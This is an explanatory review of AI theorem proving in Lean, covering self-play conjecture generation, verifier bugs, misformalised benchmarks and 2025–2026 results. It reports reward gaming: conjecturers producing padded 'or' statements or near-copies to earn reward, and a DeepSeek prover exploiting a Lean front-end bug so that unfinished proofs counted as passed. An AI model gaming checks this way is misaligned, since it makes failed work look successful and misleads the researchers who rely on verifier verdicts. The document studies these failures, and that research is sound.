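Training on a fixed collection eventually stalls, even if every statement in it is correct. Late in one of Dong and Ma's experiments, their prover made 2.5 million attempts at the statements it hadn't yet proved, and 131 succeeded. Selecting problems of suitable difficulty doesn't help when only very hard ones are left.

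One remedy is to practise on parts of the hard problems. Ren and colleagues did this by turning each subgoal into two practice theorems, one with the earlier subgoals as assumptions and one without. In the factorial problem, the last subgoal is to show that the whole expression equals (n + 1)². This takes only some algebra if the prover can assume the expansions of both factorials, but otherwise it has to work those out too. The practice theorems therefore vary in difficulty, but every subgoal is a step towards solving a problem that a person wrote.

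Dong and Ma's system, STP, goes further by training one language model in two roles. As the conjecturer, it reads a theorem with its proof, along with a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related statement. As the prover, it makes 32 attempts at each new statement and at each unproved statement in Lean Workbook. Correct proofs train the prover. A conjecture trains the conjecturer only if it passes these tests:

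- The prover succeeds in at least one attempt but no more than a quarter of them.
- The proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer started from.
- The statement isn't among the 20% with the shortest proofs relative to their own length, since a long statement with a short proof is often just complicated.

Dong and Ma then give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved human statements, so that the conjectures don't converge on a single topic.

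In one case, the model started from the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1, and conjectured that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive whole number n. This is harder but can be proved by similar methods. A less natural conjecture started from the theorem that n − 1 always divides nᵏ − 1. The model proposed that the remainder when xⁿ − 1 is divided by x − 1 is at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so this is weaker than the original theorem. Dong and Ma think it may still be useful practice, although people would be unlikely to put it in a dataset.

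Over 48 rounds, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of Lean Workbook, compared with 13.2% for the previous best system, which used expert iteration on the human statements alone. If the 20 statements that Dong and Ma examined are typical, only about 54% of the collection is provable, and STP proved roughly half of those. STP trained on the Lean Workbook problems. The table shows its results on other problems, next to those of the DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 model it started from.

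| Model | miniF2F, 128 attempts | miniF2F, 3,200 attempts | ProofNet, 128 attempts | ProofNet, 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4% | 53.3% | 15.9% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek's version after reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 54.9% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| STP, trained on Lean Workbook and conjectures | 57.2% | 61.1% | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| STP, also trained on the benchmarks' validation problems | 61.2% | 65.0% | 19.5% | 23.9% |

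Adding the validation problems seems to raise the miniF2F score by about 4 points, although the model trained with them also trained for twice as many rounds. So a few hundred human-written problems that resemble the test may matter a good deal, even alongside millions of generated ones. In a separate comparison, including the conjectures in the final training added 2 to 3 points on the two benchmarks, so their benefit extended beyond Lean Workbook.

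STP also learned to write conjectures from human examples. Its first examples came from Mathlib files in which a lemma is followed by two theorems that use it. Given the lemma and the first theorem, the model learned to write the second theorem, as the mathematician had.

### When the conjecturer games its reward

A longer experiment by some of the same researchers, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), shows why the extra rules matter. It started with the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and a fixed set of 3,323 translated problems. For each unsolved problem, a conjecturer wrote a simpler related one. The conjecturer received more reward for problems that the prover solved only rarely.

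With no other check on quality, the conjecturer began to generate statements whose conclusions were long lists of alternatives joined by "or". Fewer than 10% of the original problems had conclusions in this form, but the share among generated problems rose above 80%, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a statement can be hard to prove without being deep, because the prover has to work out which alternative to prove.

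Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the Guide, which scores each conjecture for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved problem. This prevented the collapse. They fitted curves to their results and estimate that with unlimited training the prover would solve 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, given that the estimates vary by about 1.1 points. The researchers also shaped the Guide's standards themselves. During a long trial run, they looked through generated problems, identified flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them.

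The most informative version removed both the Guide and the unsolved human problems, so the conjecturer wrote whatever earned the most reward. It produced plenty of suitably difficult problems, but the prover solved no more of the 3,323 problems than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing only the Guide hurt the results much less, so the unsolved human problems were probably what kept the conjectures useful.

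*CompassPlay* (2026) tries a reward that depends on more than difficulty. It favors a conjecture if training on its proof would change the prover's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the proof of a known theorem. The conjecturer could see that theorem and learned to copy it. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible conjectures were near-copies of the theorem they started from, many with only the names changed. Reducing the reward for conjectures worded like the theorem suppressed the copying. With this change, the method proved as many target theorems as a difficulty reward had in 150 rounds, using 40% less computing time, although each method had only one run.

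In each case the checker worked perfectly, but neither its verdicts nor the prover's success rate showed whether a conjecture was worth proving.

### Starting from axioms

Other researchers train without any human-written problems. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Poesia, Broman and colleagues describe Minimo, a system that starts with random parameters and the axioms of one subject. They tried it on propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), arithmetic, and group theory, which studies operations that can be undone.

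A model with random parameters would write gibberish, so the software lets it choose only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. In each of five rounds, Minimo wrote 200 conjectures and searched for proofs. It then trained on the results to write conjectures that were hard but provable.

At first Minimo proved only 10% to 20% of its conjectures, but it also learned from the failures. While trying to prove the false statement 2 + 1 = 0, for example, it might derive 2 + 1 = 3. It then relabels that part of the search as a proof of 2 + 1 = 3 and trains on it. Without this relabelling, the system drifted towards easy conjectures.

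Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on 35 theorems from a logic textbook and ten levels of a game that teaches people to write proofs about natural numbers. Minimo had not trained on any of these problems, but it solved more from each set as training went on. In arithmetic, only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable. The theorem is elementary, but no person had given Minimo any example proofs.

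The conjectures became harder mostly by becoming longer. In group theory, the longest proof grew from four steps to nine. The nine-step proof showed that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the element that leaves everything unchanged, so both sides equal e. Poesia and colleagues say the conjectures grew this way because Minimo can't save its theorems for later use, so it has to begin every proof from the axioms.

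Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, gave their program a library of lemmas. The program began with three axioms of propositional logic and one rule, which derives Y from X and "if X then Y". After each stage of training, it kept theorems that were general and that it had trouble proving again, because these should save the most work as lemmas. It ended up with 38 lemmas and tens of thousands of other theorems, including nine of 30 textbook problems.

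Ota and colleagues then gave the saved lemmas to OpenAI's models. With them, GPT-5 proved some textbook problems that it had failed to prove before. One of its proofs used a lemma that appears nowhere in the textbook set and looks useless at first glance. GPT-5's success is better evidence that the lemmas were worth choosing than a count of theorems, because GPT-5 had no part in choosing them. But propositional logic is a very small part of mathematics, and a computer can settle any statement in it by checking every combination of true and false.

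### Whether any system has chosen a worthwhile curriculum

Generating more theorems is not the main difficulty. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) models theorems as a network, in which two theorems are linked if every prover of a given type would do about equally well on both. If every finite group of theorems has enough links leading out of it, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially, even with a simple conjecturer that follows links at random. Nobody knows whether real mathematics meets this condition. Chen and Li also note that the growth could consist of ever more complicated sums. They suggest also counting the theorems within a few links of those the prover knows, which favors a prover that knows varied theorems over one that knows many versions of the same theorem.

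A system could also learn which concepts are worth studying. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote and improved small programs that score how interesting a new concept is. These programs led to more discoveries in elementary number theory than scoring rules written by hand. However, a program did well if it led to concepts on a preset list of well-known ones, so people had already decided which concepts counted as interesting.

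Minimo and the program by Ota and colleagues come closest to choosing a curriculum without people. People chose the axioms and the rules for keeping a theorem but supplied no problems. Both systems worked on very simple mathematics. In Lean, the successful systems have all relied on human-written problems for direction. This fits the prediction that progress slows when people stop supplying problems. One weakness in the evidence is that Bailey and colleagues counted only how many of their human-written problems the prover solved, so a conjecturer that produced good mathematics of another kind would have looked like a failure.

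A better test would start with a model that has never read any mathematics and give it Lean and a set of definitions, but no theorems or problems. The model would train on problems it chose itself. Researchers would then test it on theorems from Mathlib and compare it with a model trained on human problems with the same amount of computing power. If the two did equally well, human problems would not be necessary, and the case for giving people most of the credit would be much weaker. This result would not show whether the system could recognise an interesting question, since dull exercises can be good practice. To test that, researchers could check whether mathematicians or other provers later used its theorems in their own proofs.

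## Whether an accepted proof proves the intended theorem

A reward of 1 means only that the checking software reported success. The intended theorem could still be unproved, because the kernel might have a bug, the software around the kernel might report the wrong verdict, or the formal statement might differ in meaning from the original problem. Reinforcement learning makes these flaws more serious, because a model that happens to exploit one gets the same reward as for a real proof, and training then makes it more likely to exploit that flaw again.

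### Bugs in the kernel

Kernel bugs are rare, but one was discovered in the summer of 2026, when Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, and Lean's developers quickly fixed the bug it had exposed, according to 0dev's *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug*.

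A disproof of a famous conjecture attracts scrutiny, but nobody reads most of the proofs that a prover writes during training, so a kernel bug could distort the reward for much longer. Rechecking the proofs with a second, independently written kernel would probably catch the bug, although neither kernel can check a proof that never reaches it.

### Faults in the software around the kernel

Provers usually send their proofs to an interface program, which runs Lean and turns the response into a pass or a fail. Kripner and Straka found that one such interface had accepted 12 invalid proofs of problems in the validation half of miniF2F. The interface let the prover NanoProof apply one tactic at a time, but didn't have the kernel check what each tactic added to the proof. Lean itself rejects the invalid proof they print as an example. Twelve false successes could raise a score on 244 problems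 by as much as 4.9 points. By comparison, the last stage of reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's score on the test half by 1.2 points.

After every tactic, the kernel now checks the entire proof so far through the interface. This stops the false acceptances but causes false rejections, because when a proof splits into branches, each branch appears unfinished when the kernel checks the other. Kripner and Straka check only the part that each tactic adds. For a proof with 100 steps of equal size, that means checking 100 pieces instead of 5,050. They also recheck every finished proof directly in Lean.

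A similar fault undermined one of DeepSeek's claims. Ren and colleagues claimed that their small model had discovered an unusual way of handling the sizes of finite sets through reinforcement learning, and cited as evidence 13 PutnamBench problems that only it had solved. They printed two of the proofs in their paper. Readers on the Lean community's forum noticed that one proof ignored most of the problem's assumptions, and then found that both were incomplete.

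Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that the cause was a bug in Lean's front end, the part that turns written code into a proof for the kernel. Certain unfinished proofs triggered the bug, and the supposed skill helped to trigger it. Lean then gave no warning about the gap and never sent the theorem to the kernel, so DeepSeek's software detected no error and recorded a success.

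Forum users report that DeepSeek later revised the paper to acknowledge that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. They don't say how many of the 13 problems were affected, but the 13 are no longer good evidence that the small model had a new skill or that adding a second model makes a search more varied.

It is less clear how much reinforcement learning encouraged the trick. Rute was surprised that the model hadn't used it more, since the trick could make any statement seem proved. It appears in only one of the miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek released, in the validation half. Removing that proof lowers the validation score from 91.0% to 90.6% and leaves the test score unchanged.

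The large model's PutnamBench result also held up. Soon after the release, InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, had passed on suspicions that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". The suspicions were right about some of the small model's proofs but wrong about the large model's. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran all 49 of the large model's proofs through a stricter checker, and every one passed. However, he found that mistakes in two of the 49 formal statements had made them much too easy. After he corrected them, the model's total fell to 47.

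According to Rute, recompiling every proof would not have revealed the front-end bug. Exporting the proofs to an independent checker would also have missed it, because the faulty theorem was never in the export. Using Lean to list the axioms the theorem relied on would have worked, but only because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. Another forum user recommended building the strictest possible check into training, even if it is slower, because a lab that finds a fault later may already have used a lot of computation training its model to exploit it.

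### How a missing condition makes a theorem trivial

No checker can catch a mistake in what it has been asked to check. Suppose we want a prover to show that three positive fourth powers can add up to another fourth power. Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that this was impossible, but he was wrong. The smallest example is

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Someone might translate the problem into Lean like this, and a prover might add the second line:

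```
theorem fourth_powers : ∃ a b c d : ℕ, a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4 :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, 0, by norm_num⟩
```

The statement looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the translator forgot to say that a, b, c and d must be positive. The proof sets all four to 0. It is valid and earns the full reward. Requiring only d to be positive still allows a trivial proof, because 0⁴ + 0⁴ + 1⁴ = 1⁴. Requiring a, b and c all to be positive, as the original problem does, makes the statement hard to prove.

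The filters that developers use on translated training problems would miss this mistake. They look for a disproof of the statement or a contradiction in its assumptions, but this statement is true and has no assumptions.

Lean's conventions cause other mistakes. Natural numbers can't be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean, and dividing a number by 0 also gives 0. A theorem about differences or fractions can therefore be false, or far too easy, in cases that its author never considered. Rute also warns about conditions that ordinary language leaves unstated. "Let x and y be two numbers" often means two different numbers, but a formal statement has to include the condition x ≠ y.

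### Errors in the benchmarks

People have found misformalisations in all the main collections of test problems, although they have rarely checked a whole collection systematically.

| Benchmark | Known errors |
|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 2 of the 49 statements that DeepSeek's large model proved; later, 28 of all 672, found by Logical Intelligence |
| miniF2F | 3 of 488 corrected by Ren and colleagues, who started from a version that others had already revised |
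| CombiBench (100 combinatorics problems) | At least one statement with contradictory assumptions, which DeepSeek's model exploited |
| ProverBench (325 problems, compiled by DeepSeek) | A number of statements that are false or have contradictory assumptions |

Both PutnamBench figures are about 4%, but they measure different things. The 49 statements all had proofs, so some could be too easy but none could be false. Joseph Myers, who helped mark AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions, wrote on the forum that a 10% error rate would be fairly good for a benchmark whose compilers had not also written formal solutions to every problem.

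Correcting the errors in a benchmark can lower a weak prover's score and raise a strong prover's. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, of which four are trivial by mistake and six are false. A weak prover that can prove 10% of correct statements would solve nine of the 90 correct ones and all four trivial ones, and score 13%. A strong prover that can prove 80% would solve 72 and the same four, and score 76%. If the corrected problems are as hard as the rest, the weak prover's score falls to 10% and the strong prover's rises to 80%.

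Researchers also test provers on different versions of the same benchmark. Rute calls miniF2F a "huge mess" because it has so many versions, each with different corrections. He considers the start-up Harmonic's version the cleanest, but it divides the problems differently between the validation and test halves. Ren and colleagues made their own corrections to another group's version, while Kripner and Straka used the version released with AlphaProof. Each problem in the test half is worth 0.4 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between systems could come from differences in the problem statements.

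### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

A formal statement can also be accurate and still not address the question people wanted answered. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains that in 1934 Jean Leray showed that a flow that starts out smooth stays smooth for at least a short time. Nobody knew whether it stays smooth forever or whether part of the fluid can reach infinite speed, which mathematicians call a blow-up. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that a blow-up can happen. Another model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

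The dispute is about the theorem, not the steps of the proof. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that the proof relies on "forcing", a smooth push on the fluid from outside. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, judges that the proof seems eligible for the $1 million prize, but only through a "controversial loophole", presumably this forcing. The official wording of the prize problem allows a smooth outside force in a proof of blow-up, but the problem is often described as being about a fluid with no outside force.

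The two versions are easy to compare once we write them out:

- **With forcing:** some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force lead to a blow-up.
- **Without forcing:** some smooth starting flow leads to a blow-up with no outside force.

A proof of the version without forcing would also prove the version with forcing, because the force could be zero, but the reverse doesn't hold. OpenAI's theorem therefore resolves the prize question as written, but it doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up without an external force.

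The version with forcing is still far from trivial because the force must be smooth. Otherwise, we could invent any motion that reaches infinite speed, put it into the equations, and define the force as whatever makes them balance. The force must be smooth even at the moment of blow-up. Requiring smoothness only before then would still allow this trick, just as requiring only d to be positive didn't repair the theorem about fourth powers. Someone reading the formal statement would need to know to look for smoothness at the blow-up itself.

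Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the version with forcing. It can't determine which version was intended as the prize problem, or which one mathematicians most wanted to settle. Comparing the formal statement with the official wording wouldn't answer those questions either, because the complaint is about the official wording.

### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raised no such dispute, partly because the formal statement was already in Mathlib before anyone had a proof. The hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of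 the hypothesis to Mathlib. Levent Alpöge proved Mathlib's statement, so he had no opportunity to word it in his own favor.

Eight days before Alpöge released the proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof checked in Lean, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces.

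| Question | How people checked |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and all got the same proof file. |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Volunteers copied the statement into a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools found that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly. |
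| Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean? | Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. |

Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Such a proof protects against kernel bugs better than agreement between kernels does, because independent programmers can make the same mistake. The checkers also worked from an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so nothing in the original 17 million lines could interfere with them.

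HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes tests that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran himself. He compiled all 175,187 files. One independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. A third stopped on five files when it reached a step limit, but accepted them once he raised the limit. He also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out its having assumed the hypothesis.

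None of these tests required anyone to understand the argument, only the statement, which is one line long. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

However, that line depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. If the definition had produced a function with no zeros, the hypothesis would have been trivially true, and every checker would still have accepted the proof. The best protection against this is that people had already used the definitions for other mathematics, because a badly wrong definition would be unlikely to lead to the right theorem. Loeffler and Stoll's project used the zeta function and its relatives, the Dirichlet L-functions, to prove Dirichlet's theorem that a sequence such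 as 3, 7, 11, 15, which goes up by the same amount each time, contains infinitely many primes if its first term and its step share no factor greater than 1.

People also need to read the statement to know how much the proof covers. Alpöge's files also prove a generalised Riemann hypothesis, but unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that this version covers only Dirichlet L-functions, not the wider families to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

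### How far software can compare statements

Exact comparison works well when a trusted formal statement already exists. In August 2026, Anthropic had its Claude models write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, based on the known proof. People wrote only the one-line goal. The models wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's and proved them. The proof ran to about 13 million lines, and software confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026).

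People didn't need to check the intermediate statements, because a mistake in one can't make the final theorem false. A lemma that differs from what was intended either still helps with the proof or turns out to be useless. This is evidence that software can write most of the formal statements in a large project, but weaker evidence that it can be trusted with the final one, which people wrote. Fermat's theorem is also unusually easy to state, since it needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. A statement about fluids needs definitions of smoothness, force and blow-up, and a person has to check each of them.

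Most contest problems have no trusted formal version, so a program checking a formal statement would have to compare the Lean code with the problem in ordinary language. *ProofGate*, a 2026 audit of 635 published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another prover, includes an automatic score for how well each formal statement matches the original problem. It combines this score with tests of the axioms, the tactics and whether the statement has a counterexample. The score can help people decide which statements to read first, but it is an estimate, unlike the kernel's check of a proof. Two statements that differ by one small condition may look almost identical but differ greatly in difficulty.

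Another approach is to have two people translate a problem separately, then use a prover to show that their versions are equivalent, meaning that each implies the other. But any two true statements are equivalent in this sense, so a prover that can prove both versions can also prove that they are equivalent, even if one is trivial. The faulty version of the fourth-power theorem would pass as soon as the prover found a counterexample to Euler's conjecture. The test is more informative if the prover is limited to routine steps that are too weak to prove either version from scratch.

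Rute suggests that people who compile benchmarks write their own formal proofs of the trickier problems. This would expose false statements, because attempts to prove them would fail. It often wouldn't expose a statement that is too easy, because a proof of the intended theorem usually proves the weaker version as well. For example, the numbers 95,800, 217,519, 414,560 and 422,481 satisfy the fourth-power statement whether or not it requires positive numbers.

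A suspiciously short proof, such as a one-line solution to a famous problem, is a reason to reread the formal statement. Tsoukalas found the two faulty PutnamBench statements by reading the model's proofs alongside proofs in ordinary language. A missing condition that shortened a proof from 300 lines to 200 would be much harder to notice.

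## Whether the ability extends beyond competitions and needs a formal checker

Even when every formal statement is right, a high score on school contest problems doesn't show that a prover can handle other mathematics. The evidence in 2025 was discouraging. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did well on miniF2F but proved only 49 of the 658 undergraduate problems in PutnamBench. It proved 12 of the 77 CombiBench combinatorics problems that Ren and colleagues tried, and scored 37.1% on ProofNet's textbook exercises. They found these results promising because the training problems came mostly from school algebra and number theory. The lower scores could mean that the model had learned habits that suit school contests, or that university problems are harder.

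### The standings in 2026

A year later, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) described a prover that also learned from Lean's feedback. It solved every problem in miniF2F and 587 of the 672 in PutnamBench. It also solved 87 of the 100 problems in FATE-H, which covers graduate-level algebra, and 34 of the 100 in FATE-X, whose algebra problems are at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam.

More computation per problem doesn't explain the jump on PutnamBench. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 made 1,024 attempts at each problem, or about 7 million tokens per problem if these attempts were as long as its attempts on miniF2F. Leanstral made eight attempts at each problem. It solved 493 problems with up to 1 million tokens per attempt, or 8 million per problem, and 44 with up to 50,000 tokens per attempt.

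A likelier explanation is that the two models used Lean differently, so similar rewards reinforced different ways of working. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote each proof in one go, and Lean checked it at the end. Leanstral submits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises, as it practised doing in training. In a second kind of training exercise, it edited files and looked up definitions as a programmer would.

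Some of the skill carries over to software. Leanstral trained mainly on mathematics, but Mistral AI reports that it proved how long insertions and deletions take in AVL trees, a common data structure. Transfer may also work in the other direction. Logical Intelligence fine-tuned its Aleph prover to prove properties of computer code, and Aleph later solved all of PutnamBench.

The software tests also involved deciding what to prove. Mistral AI had Leanstral read code from 57 projects, work out what the programmers intended, and write properties the code should have. The code violated 47 of these properties, but only 11 violations pointed to genuine bugs, five of which were new. The large share of false alarms fits the view that stating the right theorem is a separate skill from proving it.

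PutnamBench can no longer distinguish between the best systems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) reports that by the end of September 2026, five systems had reported solving all 672 problems. Four of them received the answers in the formal statements, while the fifth, Midas Prover, had to find the answers as well as prove them.

### General-purpose models overtake the specialists

Specialised provers no longer lead on the harder collections. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a simple way to work in Lean, without telling them how to divide up the proof. The model edits a file, and after every edit Lean compiles it and returns the errors and remaining goals. The model can also search Mathlib. Every so often it summarises its progress and starts again from the summary, until a final checker accepts the proof or the money runs out.

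The table compares some of their results with the scores of provers trained on whether Lean accepted their proofs. FC100-solved is a sample of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled.

| Collection | Trained with Lean's verdicts | General-purpose models in h1 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (672 problems) | Leanstral 1.5: 587 | GPT-5.5: 670 |
| FATE-X (100) | Leanstral 1.5: 34 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 90; DeepSeek V4 Flash: 43 |
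| FC100-solved (100) | AlphaProof: 50 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 78; DeepSeek V4 Flash: 64 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, at about $8 each. It proved only 14 of 23 theorems from another PhD-level collection.

These results weaken the case for training a separate prover, but they don't show that formal reward is unnecessary. Moalla and colleagues call most of the leading models "black boxes", and OpenAI may well have used feedback from Lean in training GPT-5.6 Sol. Moalla and colleagues also can't tell how many of the older benchmark problems the models had seen, although the 2026 Olympiad problems were new to the models.

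The models still depend heavily on Lean while they work. Moalla and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 100 PutnamBench problems with a budget of $20 per problem. It solved 69 in their own set-up, where it could make small edits and check each one, and 18 in an older set-up, where it had to rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. A general-purpose model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what access to Lean it had.

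The same system also tried 236 formal statements that a public collection listed as open, and it settled eight. One was a conjecture that a certain sequence of whole numbers follows the rule a(n) = 4a(n−1) − a(n−3) + a(n−4). So the ability extends beyond problems with known solutions, as we'd expect if these systems reason. But the system settled only about 3% of the conjectures, and people had written down all of them. We'd also expect this result if the ability extends mainly to problems that someone has already stated.

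Progress is uneven across subjects. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, collected 321 university-level problems from 13 areas of mathematics. They could put only 298 into Lean, because Mathlib lacked what the others needed. The best model they tested, Goedel-Prover-V2, proved 21.9%. Every system whose results they broke down by subject scored zero on topology, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could search the library and use Lean's feedback. This supports the prediction that provers do best where people have built a large formal library, though Yuan and colleagues note that the mix of subjects in the training data could also explain it.

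### Altering and combining known problems

A prover that understands a proof should be able to cope with small changes to the theorem. Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, tested this with 75 inequalities, each of which they had already proved in Lean. They made two new problems from each one:

- **Doubled:** they copied the inequality with new variable names and combined the copies, usually by multiplying them.
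- **Substituted:** they replaced each variable with a simple expression, such as its square.

A simplified example starts with the inequality x² + y² ≥ 2xy for positive numbers. Multiplying it by the same inequality in z and w gives (x² + y²)(z² + w²) ≥ 4xyzw, and replacing x and y with their squares gives x⁴ + y⁴ ≥ 2x²y². Anyone who can prove the original should find both versions easy to prove.

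The table shows results for the 25 inequalities based on the AM–GM inequality, which says that the average of non-negative numbers is never less than their geometric mean (√(xy) for two numbers). Each model had 3,200 attempts per problem, and each problem is worth 4 points.

| Model | Original | Doubled | Substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, small version | 96% | 84% | 76% |
| Kimina-Prover, small version | 80% | 44% | 64% |
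| STP | 64% | 44% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a general-purpose model | 60% | 44% | 44% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 15 of the original inequalities but only one of the doubled ones. The general-purpose model matched it on the originals and did far better on the variants. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 held up best, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning to split proofs into subgoals may have helped.

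Even DeepSeek-Prover-V2 didn't fully exploit the repetition. On the problems it could solve, its success rate per attempt fell from about 50% on the originals to 25% on the variants. In a doubled problem, a person would prove the inequality once and use it twice. The 25% rate is roughly what would result on those problems if the model instead proved each copy from scratch, since two independent attempts with a 50% chance each would both succeed a quarter of the time.

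Zhao and colleagues then supplied the Lean proof of the original inequality and asked for a proof of the variant. They conclude that models still struggle, so the weakness must be in combining results, but their numbers are more mixed. With 128 attempts, the general-purpose model in the table rose from 33% to 84% on doubled versions of inequalities based on Cauchy–Schwarz, another standard result, but fell from 19% to 16% on doubled AM–GM problems. They ran this test only on general-purpose models, so it doesn't show whether a specialised prover could have used the help.

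Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned another prover, Goedel-Prover, on about 8,000 proofs of problems built from the 25 AM–GM inequalities. Its score on doubled AM–GM problems rose from 4% to 56%, but its scores on other inequalities and on substituted problems barely changed. This is some of the clearest evidence that training produces habits suited to the training problems, although the fine-tuning used imitation of proofs rather than reinforcement learning.

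A verifier reward favors whichever method works more often. Several models wrote in their comments that they would use AM–GM, but then called `nlinarith` with a list of squares instead. OpenAI's prover did much the same with the triangle inequality in 2022.

These models are now old, and newer tests have not used the strongest systems. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, found that reordering a statement's arguments or changing its notation could take DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from almost certain success to almost certain failure. They therefore divided the attempts among several rewordings of the theorem. A proof of any one of them counts, because the prover can start the proof with the steps that reword the theorem. This raised scores without any new training, so some failures on a single wording don't show that a theorem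 is beyond the model.

Yuan and colleagues had mathematicians rewrite 30 of their problems more thoroughly. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in their original form and none only in their rewritten form. For GPT-5.4 the counts were two and one, which is no evidence of a difference. Some rewritten versions may also be harder. In one original, the prover must show that all weighted averages of three points form a certain triangle. The rewritten version refers instead to the smallest convex set containing the points, so the prover must also know that this is the same set.

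### Olympiad gold in ordinary language

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had each solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, writing the proofs in ordinary language. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI's five solutions earned 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score. Harmonic's system, which worked in Lean, also solved five. So a year after AlphaProof, using Lean no longer gave a system an advantage at the Olympiad.

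The companies used unreleased models. Scientific American reports that in a parallel test of models publicly available at the time, none produced a completely correct solution. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation couldn't confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

The result shows that a model can reach this level without Lean checking its work during the contest, though the companies may have used formal proofs in training. It also weakens the argument that formal reward is needed because models reasoning in ordinary language make too many plausible mistakes to be reliable on hard problems. By 2025 the best of them could avoid or catch such mistakes often enough for a gold medal.

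### Training with a learned judge

If Lean doesn't supply the reward, another language model can read each proof and score it. *MaxProof*, a post from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, describes this kind of training in detail. It credits DeepSeekMath-V2, a later DeepSeek model, as one of the first open models to train stably this way on hard mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2 assesses its own proofs, with a further check on the assessments. MiniMax used leading models from outside the company because its own models didn't assess proofs well enough.

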